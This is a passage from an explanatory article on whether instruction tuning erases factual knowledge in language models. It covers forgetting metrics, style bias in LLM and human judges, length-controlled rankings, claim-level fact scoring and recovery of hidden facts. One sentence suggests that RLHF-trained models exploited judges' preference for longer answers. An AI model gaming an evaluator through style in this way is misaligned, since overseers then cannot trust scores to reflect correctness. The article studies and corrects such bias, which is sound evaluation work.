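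Tuning seems to make models more likely to choose "Unknown", which affects comparisons with base models. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the tuned versions chose it more often than the base versions, but in the two largest this gap mostly disappeared. An "Unknown" option can therefore make a small tuned model look less capable than it is. However, these questions supplied all the necessary premises, so they tested logic rather than memory. On multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and medical exam questions, the extra option made little difference.

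### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon and colleagues compare the answers question by question, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. An item that the model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as backward transfer. For $N$ questions:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}$$

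$$BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 0 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}} = 1\}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the model got question $i$ right and 0 if it didn't, and $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds. The change in the average score is $BT - F$.

Models can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing, which complicates the comparison. If two models answer true-or-false questions at random, the first will be right and the second wrong on a quarter of them. $F$ is then 0.25, even though neither model had any knowledge of the answers.

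Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. With four options, each lucky guess comes with three unlucky ones on average. The share of answers that are right by luck is therefore $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$, where $\bar a$ is the model's accuracy. Multiplying the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it gives the forgetting expected by chance, which they subtract:

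$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

They correct backward transfer in the same way, and the chance term comes to the same number.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, tuning lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, with 150 correct answers lost and 50 gained. The base model's lucky guesses account for 0.2/3 of the questions, or about 67. Multiplying that fraction by the tuned model's error rate of 0.3 gives $F_{\text{chance}} = 0.02$, or 20 questions.

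| | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | 150 | 50 |
| Expected by chance | 20 | 20 |
| Adjusted | 130 | 30 |

$F_{\text{true}}$ is therefore 0.13. Harmon and colleagues give an example with the same two accuracies but raw forgetting of 10%. They say this adjusts to about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

The correction is too small if the model guesses again after training. It uses the error rate over all questions, most of which the model knows the answers to, but lucky guesses occur only on questions the model doesn't know. If the model still doesn't know those answers after training, a new guess will be wrong three times in four, so 50 of the 67 lucky answers would become wrong rather than 20.

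The example is consistent even with a model that learned nothing during tuning. If each model either knows an answer or guesses, the base model knew 733 answers and the assistant knows 600. Suppose the assistant forgot 133 facts and now guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. It gets about 100 of the forgotten questions wrong, along with 50 that the base model had guessed correctly, for a total of 150 lost answers. It also guesses correctly on a quarter of the 200 questions that the base model got wrong, which accounts for all 50 gains.

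In that case, the adjusted loss of 130 is close to the real loss of 133 only because two errors nearly cancel. The formula fails to remove 30 lucky guesses, which raises the estimate, and misses 33 forgotten facts that the assistant guesses correctly, which lowers it. The adjusted gain is 30, but the real gain is zero. If the assistant tends to repeat the base model's guesses, fewer answers change by chance and these errors shrink.

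The model's guesses may also not be spread evenly across the four options. If it can always rule out two wrong options, it has a one in two chance of guessing correctly between the other two. Its 200 wrong answers would then imply about 200 lucky guesses, three times as many as the formula assumes.

Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one, which counts only questions where two runs agreed before training and two runs agreed after it. The two measures were highly correlated across the tests. This correlation supports using the adjusted figures to find where forgetting is greatest, but it is weaker evidence for exactly how much was forgotten. The stricter measure can also still include lucky guesses, because a model that consistently favors one option can make the same guess twice.

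Open-ended questions largely avoid the guessing problem, because a model that has never encountered the Port Ellery lighthouse is very unlikely to name Marta Quill by luck. They can also reveal losses that multiple-choice tests miss, as the Olmo 3 scores showed. But they are harder to mark. A marker has to decide whether "M. Quill" or "the Quill family firm" is close enough, and a long reply can mention the right name alongside several wrong ones. Open-ended questions are still worth using for claims about recall, and researchers can ask the same questions in multiple-choice form to see whether the model still recognises the answers it no longer produces.

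### What instruction tuning changed

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nine pairs of base models and instruction-tuned assistants from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Llama 3.1 families. They classify adjusted forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20% and high above 20%. Averaged over all categories, adjusted forgetting ranged from 6.7% to 13.0% and adjusted backward transfer from 7.4% to 11.4%. The table shows the percentage of answers lost and gained in five of the nine categories.

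| Category | Qwen 2.5 7B, lost / gained | Qwen 2.5 32B, lost / gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
| Maths | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |

Losses were greatest in Culture and Knowledge, but these category names are misleading, so the losses are not necessarily strong evidence that tuning damages factual memory. Culture consists of two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film similar to some others. Knowledge includes MMLU's questions on "global facts" and miscellaneous subjects, but also tests of counting objects and reading short stories, which a model can fail without having forgotten any facts.

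The prompts may also explain part of the Culture result. The base models' prompts included worked examples, which could have shown what the test setters meant by a plausible sentence or a similar film, but the assistants' prompts did not. Testing the assistants with the same examples would show how much of the loss remained.

Liberal arts and science are closer to what most people mean by factual knowledge, since they cover MMLU subjects such as history, geography and anatomy. Losses were low in both, and the gains in science were about twice as large as the losses or more. Comparing individual answers also reveals losses that an average score can hide. In liberal arts, the 7B Qwen model's losses and gains differed by less than a point, so its average score hardly changed, even though 6.6% of its answers, corrected for chance, went from right to wrong.

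Part of that 6.6% probably comes from guessing. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, about 6% of the base model's liberal arts answers were right by luck. If the assistant guessed again on those questions, nearly 5% of all answers would change from right to wrong, whereas the formula removes only 1 to 2%. Lucky guesses that failed the second time could therefore account for around half of the reported loss. But the test may also have missed facts that became harder to recall, because the questions were multiple-choice and the assistants could reason before answering.

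The clearest gains are in maths, but many of them probably come from how the models answered. Most of the maths questions are from MMLU, and the assistants worked through these step by step while the base models answered directly. Harmon and colleagues also attribute the gains to better elicitation of what the models had already learned.

Larger models generally forgot less. Average forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion weights to 6.7% at 32 billion among the ordinary Qwen models, and from 13.0% to 8.4% among the Coder models. Losses in the Knowledge category did not follow this pattern. They were 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% for the ordinary Qwen models in order of size, and the largest Coder model lost more in this category than the smallest. The overall trend is therefore weak evidence that larger models retain facts better.

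Training a base model to write long chains of reasoning led to similar losses. QwQ-32B and the 32B Qwen assistant started from the same base model. QwQ lost slightly less overall, 5.4% against 6.7%, and gained slightly more, 10.3% against 8.2%. But it still lost 15.7% in Culture and 13.2% in Knowledge.

As Harmon and colleagues note, an answer counted as forgotten may still be in the model but harder to elicit.

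### Knowledge, habits and following instructions

In CapTrack, Thede and colleagues separately score a model's ability (CAN), default behaviour (WILL) and instruction-following (HOW). CAN includes recalling facts, reasoning and handling reworded questions. WILL includes how often the model refuses and how long its replies are. HOW includes whether it keeps to a required format or remembers an earlier instruction.

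They applied the framework to seven finished assistants with 4 to 80 billion weights, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained each one further on a mixture of general data and either legal or medical data. The SFT mixtures had 60,000 examples, half from the specialist field, and the models trained on them once. The table shows the changes after SFT with the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family.

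| Score | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Length of replies | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | WILL | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the key points | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points, so a fall of 4.3% would take a score of 50 to just under 48. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring change this way makes high-scoring models look more stable, because losing 5 points is a fall of 5.6% from a score of 90 but 12.5% from a score of 40.

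In Llama and Gemma, style changed far more than knowledge and skills did. The smaller drop in knowledge and skills is weak evidence of lost factual knowledge, because four of the six tests in that category involve maths or programming, and Thede and colleagues attribute most of the decline to those four. The other two are MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and PopQA, the only one of the six that mainly tests recall. The researchers give no separate result for PopQA. If they are right about maths and programming, factual recall probably fell less than the category as a whole.

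A change in response style may also have caused some of the decline in ability. After SFT, the Llama models wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps on harder problems, and a model that writes out fewer steps is more likely to make mistakes. Shorter replies could also lower PopQA scores, because they may mention fewer names. CAN is supposed to measure ability under ideal prompting, but Thede and colleagues used fixed inference settings instead of adapting them to each model. CAN scores can therefore still depend on aspects of response style that tuning has changed.

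SFT can strongly affect a model's readiness to answer, as one of the WILL tests shows. Thede and colleagues gave the models long texts with the final question removed. After SFT on the legal mixture, the models refused more often, and the rate at which they attempted a response fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. They class these falls as major to catastrophic, though they accept that more caution can be desirable. Refusing also seems a sensible response to a prompt without a question. If a model showed the same caution on ordinary factual questions, it could appear to have lost knowledge.

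DPO changed the models much less than SFT. In the main experiments, differences in the training data or DPO's lower learning rate could have caused this. Thede and colleagues therefore compared the two methods using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average loss was 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. This is probably because DPO compares the model with a frozen earlier copy during training, which discourages large changes.

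The averages in the matched test cover all the capabilities in CapTrack, including reply length and formatting, so they don't show that DPO preserves facts five times as well as SFT. DPO also didn't reduce the models' other abilities less simply because it taught them less. In the main experiments, it raised the 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on a set of legal tasks by 15.4%, compared with 9.6% for SFT. The Olmo 3 results, in which PopQA scores rose during DPO in all four models, are still more direct evidence about facts.

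## Keeping style out of the score

A change in style can also hide a loss of knowledge. Thede and colleagues scored style separately from ability, but many evaluations of assistants rely on a single judgement of which reply is better. A judge can prefer a confident, well-organised reply even if it names the wrong designer for the Port Ellery lighthouse.

### Models that learned to sound like ChatGPT

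By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on publicly available ChatGPT output, including about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT and 27,000 replies from a research collection. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitation replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

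The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81% of the time, and a second ChatGPT reply 83% of the time. The share of replies that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example about two methods of reinforcement learning, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

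Factual scores moved in the opposite direction. The table shows results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31. The last column gives results for models tuned instead on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

| LLaMA model | Untuned | Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

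The larger imitation model answered about half as many questions correctly as ChatGPT, yet crowd workers usually thought its replies were at least as good. The accuracy comparison is reasonably fair because both models write in the same style. The drop from the untuned models is harder to interpret. Gudibande and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, which accepts "Marta Quill" but rejects "Marta Quill designed the lighthouse", so a model that had learned to write full sentences could lose points without losing any facts. Training on short answers would have the opposite effect. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between conversational training data and the tests, and think the models' underlying knowledge was largely unaffected.

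The study therefore shows that people's ratings can be high while factual accuracy is low. It is much weaker evidence that conversational tuning erases facts.

### What judges reward

The crowd workers might have preferred the imitation models' replies for good reasons, such as clearer explanations. To find out how much style counts, researchers have to vary style and correctness separately. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual errors and language errors. They corrected answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. Crowd workers, 20 experts with master's degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the answers in pairs.

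Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An answer type with rating $R_A$ should win this share of its comparisons with a type rated $R_B$, counting a tie as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
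| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. It also rated answers with major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. But when two answers were well written and the same length, its ratings imply that the correct one would beat the one with major errors 97% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts and 59% for the crowd workers. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

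Some of the preference for length is reasonable. A 100-word answer can include more useful advice than a 50-word one, and the instructions to the model judges included "level of detail" in the criteria. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became much better at penalising factual errors, but the crowd workers didn't improve significantly. A person who doesn't know who designed the lighthouse can't judge an answer's accuracy without looking it up.

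Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered the replies of one model, a tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and measured how much its score fell on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark judged by a language model. They changed one important fact in each reply themselves, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies in other styles without changing any facts.

| Change to every reply | Fall in score |
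|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the factual change affected one statement while the style changes affected every sentence. Still, someone using this benchmark to check for an alignment tax would see the score drop steeply if the model became brief, but would barely notice if it got one important fact wrong in every reply.

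Newer judges have some of the same faults. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared pairs of replies with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four models chose the markdown version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges of scientific ideas when only the writing style changes.

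Padding sways judges less than it used to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless filler to replies and measured the resulting bias, which was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax models. Other tests check whether false authority sways judges. In one example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a wrong answer cites a 2021 paper for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%, and the judge has to prefer a plain statement that nothing happens.

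### Readers who trust fluent errors

Two recent experiments suggest that conversational style sways ordinary users at least as easily. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which gave every participant false information. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational than when it was less so.

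The researchers also gave some participants a warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button used it, but people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so that button probably looks more effective than it is. McVerry doesn't report how large any of these effects were.

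Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that communication scientists there compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers, and users rated the two equally highly. The users may still have taken the errors into account, marking the eloquent system down for its mistakes and up for its manner by about the same amount. Either way, a developer couldn't have used the ratings to tell which system was right.

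In a 24-person study at Aalborg University, participants generally rated confident answers as more credible, but some lost trust when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself.

Preference optimisation relies on judgements like these, so the same preference for fluent replies can shape a model during training and then raise its score in the evaluation.

### Removing length and formatting from a ranking

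One remedy is to estimate how much style affects the verdicts and subtract that effect. The automatic benchmark AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 as a judge to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length changes this score. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when instructed to be concise and 64.3% when instructed to give as much detail as possible.

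Their correction starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ again turns a score into a probability. $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's reply is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on length, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate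 how often the judge would have preferred the model's reply if both replies had been equally long.

Suppose the fit gives an assistant a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1, and the instruction term is zero. On a prompt where its reply is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$:

| | Sum inside $\sigma$ | Probability of winning |
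|---|---|---|
| As judged | −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36 | 59% |
| Length term set to zero | −0.4 | 40% |

The assistant seemed better than the baseline only because it wrote more. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score under the three instructions varied only from 41.9 to 51.6%. Some of the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

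Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, applies the same idea to these votes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Each model has a strength $\beta$. Each $z_k$ is the normalised difference between the two replies in one feature of style, either length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The difference is relative to the total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the other three was above 0.031. With all four features in the equation, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a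 later version that adds emojis and emotional tone.

### When the better replies are also the longer ones

Neither equation contains a term for correctness, so if an assistant writes more when it knows the answer, the length term includes the effect of being right.

In an extreme, invented case, two assistants write long replies when they know the answer and short ones when they don't. The long replies exceed the baseline's length by as much as the short ones fall below it. The judge's choices depend only on correctness, and it prefers a correct reply to the baseline's 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Without the instruction term, the fitted equation gives both assistants a model term of zero, because length alone predicts the verdicts as well as possible.

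| | Correct replies | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| Second assistant | 25% | 35% | 50% |

The first assistant answers three times as many questions correctly, but the correction makes the two look identical. Dubois and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure with GPT-4's replies. They cut most of the replies to a few characters and left alone those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple length correction raised it to 25.9%, because it treated the losses as an effect of short length. They therefore added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

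LMSYS acknowledges the same limit. Its example is a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make a reply both longer and better. Only an experiment can separate the effect of length from that of quality, by changing a reply's length while keeping its facts the same, as Feuer and colleagues did.

Checking the corrected score against human votes doesn't solve this. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Arena voters have their own taste for style and may not check facts. Even a perfect correction can't supply information the judge never had. If voters don't know whether Quill or Ferrand designed the lighthouse, their votes are still guesses after the effect of length is removed.

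### Marking short answers against a key

For factual questions, a better solution is to give the marker the right answer. The tests of recall discussed so far, such as TriviaQA and PopQA, do this, but style can still affect the score through the marking rule. Exact match penalises answers written as full sentences, and searching a reply for the right name favours replies that mention several names.

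A fairer rule is to have both models end with one short answer and to mark only that answer, accepting alternative spellings and other names for the same thing. A reply that names Quill first and then settles on Ferrand counts as wrong. Researchers can then mark a sample from each model by hand to check that the rule doesn't reject a larger share of one model's right answers than of the other's.

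### Checking a long reply claim by claim

Users also ask for explanations and biographies, which have no single right answer. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way of scoring these. It breaks a reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a reference source. "Marta Quill, an engineer from Leith, designed the lighthouse in 1874" would become three or four such statements. The score of a reply $y$ is the share of its claims $A_y$ that the source $C$ supports:

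$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The model's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. A cheerful opening contains no factual claim, so it does not affect the score. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the two steps of extracting and checking claims. It also states the method's assumptions, including that every claim matters equally and that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it.

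These assumptions still let style affect the score somewhat. A chatty reply that adds "lighthouses help ships to navigate" gains as much for that easy claim as it would for naming the designer. A true claim that is missing from the source counts against the model.

Length is a bigger problem because the score measures precision (the share of claims that are true) but not recall (the share of relevant facts that the reply includes). Suppose a model starts with the claims it is most sure of. Its first five claims about a subject are right 90% of the time, the next five 70%, and the five after that 50%. The table shows the model's average score if it stops after the first, second or third group.

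| Claims in the reply | True | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.70 |

The longest reply contains more than twice as many true claims as the shortest and nine times as many false ones, so a reader could fairly call it more informative or less reliable. All three replies come from the same model with the same knowledge, so tuning that made its replies longer could lower its score by 20 points without removing any of that knowledge. Longer replies, rather than lost knowledge, may also explain why the model that Ghosh and colleagues tuned on LIMA's long replies invented papers by Einstein. Conversely, an assistant that has lost facts can keep a high score by writing less or by declining to write about subjects it no longer knows well.

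Asking both models for the same number of claims removes much of this effect. To measure recall as well, researchers need a list, written before they see either model's answer, of the facts a full reply would include. A missing fact is still ambiguous, because the assistant may know Quill's name and have left it out for brevity. Researchers can ask a direct question about each missing fact, such as who designed the lighthouse, and mark the answer against the key.

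## Are lost answers erased or only harder to reach?

Checking an assistant's answers against an answer key can show that it no longer names Marta Quill, but not whether the fact is gone from the weights or only hidden. If the fact is hidden, a small intervention that adds no information about the lighthouse, such as a new prompt or a little training on other subjects, should bring it back. If it is gone, the assistant will name Quill reliably only after someone supplies her name again.

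### What counts as recovery

Recovering a lost answer shows that the model still had the fact, unless the answer came from somewhere else. A multiple-choice question contains the answer, and the text used for retraining may contain it too. A model can also work out a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues have a separate category for facts that a model doesn't appear to encode but gets right after reasoning, perhaps by deducing them from other facts or making an educated guess.

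Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, turned this idea into a formal criterion. Training on dataset $A$ produces model $M_A$. Further training on dataset $B$ produces $M_B$, which does much worse on questions about $A$. The researchers then train $M_B$ on a third dataset, $A'$, which shares no facts with $A$ or $B$. If $L_A$ is the loss on questions about $A$, then $M_B$ had kept its knowledge if

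$$L_A(M_{A'}) = L_A(M_A)$$

They call a loss that meets this condition spurious forgetting. In practice, recovery is rarely complete, so it helps to calculate the share of the loss that came back:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{tuned}}}{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{tuned}}}$$

If a score falls from 80 to 40 and an intervention raises it to 70, the share of the loss recovered, $R$, is 75%. The remaining quarter of the loss may be erased or may need a different intervention. Researchers should give the original model the same intervention, because practice can raise the score of a model that has forgotten nothing.

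### Asking in a different way

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan made the best-known argument for hidden abilities in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They proposed that a model implicitly works out which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. One way to write the idea is

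$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, T)$$

where $T$ is a possible task. Suppose a model names Quill with probability 0.9 when it treats the question as trivia and 0.1 when it treats it as a request for friendly conversation. If it gives the trivia reading a probability of 0.95, it names Quill 86% of the time. If tuning lowers that probability to 0.3, it names her only 34% of the time, although neither 0.9 nor 0.1 has changed.

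To test this, Kotha and colleagues made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so with real language models they translated the prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability lost through tuning on code. We would normally expect translation to make a task harder, so the improvement is good evidence that the abilities had survived. However, these were skills rather than stored facts.

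In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four-option medical exam questions. Its exact-match score fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA, while its MMLU score outside medicine rose slightly. They then examined 300 TriviaQA questions that the base model had answered correctly and the tuned model had not. For 77.3% of them, the tuned model's reply was too long or in the wrong format. The other replies were wrong names, refusals, or valid answers that exact match had rejected. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

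Most of this "forgetting" was therefore a problem with how the model wrote its answers. But format and length caused only 232 of the 300 failures, and the prompt recovered 270 answers, so it must have recovered at least 38 that failed for other reasons. The model may have lost the remaining 30 facts, or they may need yet another prompt.

Tuning on four-option exam questions is especially likely to disrupt a model's short free-form answers, so the result may not carry over to chat assistants. Khalil and Mourad, for example, found that giving the Gemma 3 assistants the base model's prompts did not improve their answers about the areas of lakes.

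*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test with a stronger hint, which gives the model the first token of the answer and lets it complete the rest. For the lighthouse, the researcher would write "Marta" and see whether the model continues with "Quill". This gives away part of the answer, so the test also tries wrong first tokens of the same kind, to which the model had given the same probability as the right one.

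### Retraining on other people's facts

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know exactly which facts a model had learned, so they invented 200,000 people and gave each one a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a new language model on biographies of 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about some of those people. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

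Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. Most of the attributes were random, so the model could learn very little about the second half's answers from the first half. It had clearly kept almost all of the old facts even when it failed to give them.

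The disruption seemed to begin in the model's bottom layers, which process the text first. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the final training with these layers frozen, so their weights could not change.

| Treatment | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| Training on the new people only | 11% |
| The same, with seven bottom layers frozen and training stopped early | 44% |
| Training with 20% of the old questions mixed in | 77% |
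| Training on the new people, then a pass through half of the old questions | 96% |

Freezing the bottom layers prevented only about 37% of the loss in this experiment, although Hou and colleagues write in their survey that it "largely prevents" spurious forgetting. Freezing can also make new facts harder to learn. In a test of updating facts in Llama 3 8B, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

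The 96% recovery is the clearest result in this debate, but also one of the most artificial. The model had memorised every biography almost perfectly, and each person appeared in five of them. In real pretraining text, some facts appear millions of times and others only once. The experiment shows that an 89-point drop can leave nearly all the facts intact, but not that rare facts would survive as well as common ones.

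### One shift that hides many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, help explain how a little training can hide so much knowledge. They also used invented people, but split them into two sets with separate lists of possible answers. For example, people in set A might come only from one list of cities, and people in set B only from another. After training a model on both sets, they tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about set A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

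The explanation involves the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers split the change in these scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the set of scores after $t$ training steps. The common shift $c(t)$ is the average change for all old facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to one fact. In an invented example, suppose all the new facts have Ines Dahl as their answer. The scores for the lighthouse question might then change like this:

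| Stage | Quill | Ferrand | Dahl | Answer | Answer without the common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Quill | Quill |
| Collapse | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Dahl | Quill |
| Long after | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Ferrand | Ferrand |

During the collapse, the fact is otherwise intact, but a push towards the new answers overwhelms it. Much later, most of that push has gone, but Quill's own score has fallen, so removing the rest of the push doesn't help. In the experiment, subtracting the common shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

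Palit and colleagues then tested a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They selected facts the model could already recall, then tuned it on documents that stated new facts about either invented people or real products. Recall of the old facts fell either way. With the invented people, recall recovered by itself and then declined again, but with the products it never recovered by itself. To undo the common shift, they broke the change in each weight matrix into simple components and subtracted the largest. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random component of the same size did nothing.

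Resetting all the weights to their old values would also restore the old facts, but the edit is more informative because it kept some of what the model had learned. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones. A single component of each change is also unlikely to contain thousands of separate answers, so most of the old facts must have remained elsewhere in the weights.

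This is strong evidence that tuning can hide real facts in a real model. But it comes from one small model, tuned on statements of fact and not on an assistant's replies. The researchers also made sure that no new answer began with the same token as the answer to an old fact they were tracking. Answers in ordinary fine-tuning data would overlap more.

### Returning the model to ordinary web text

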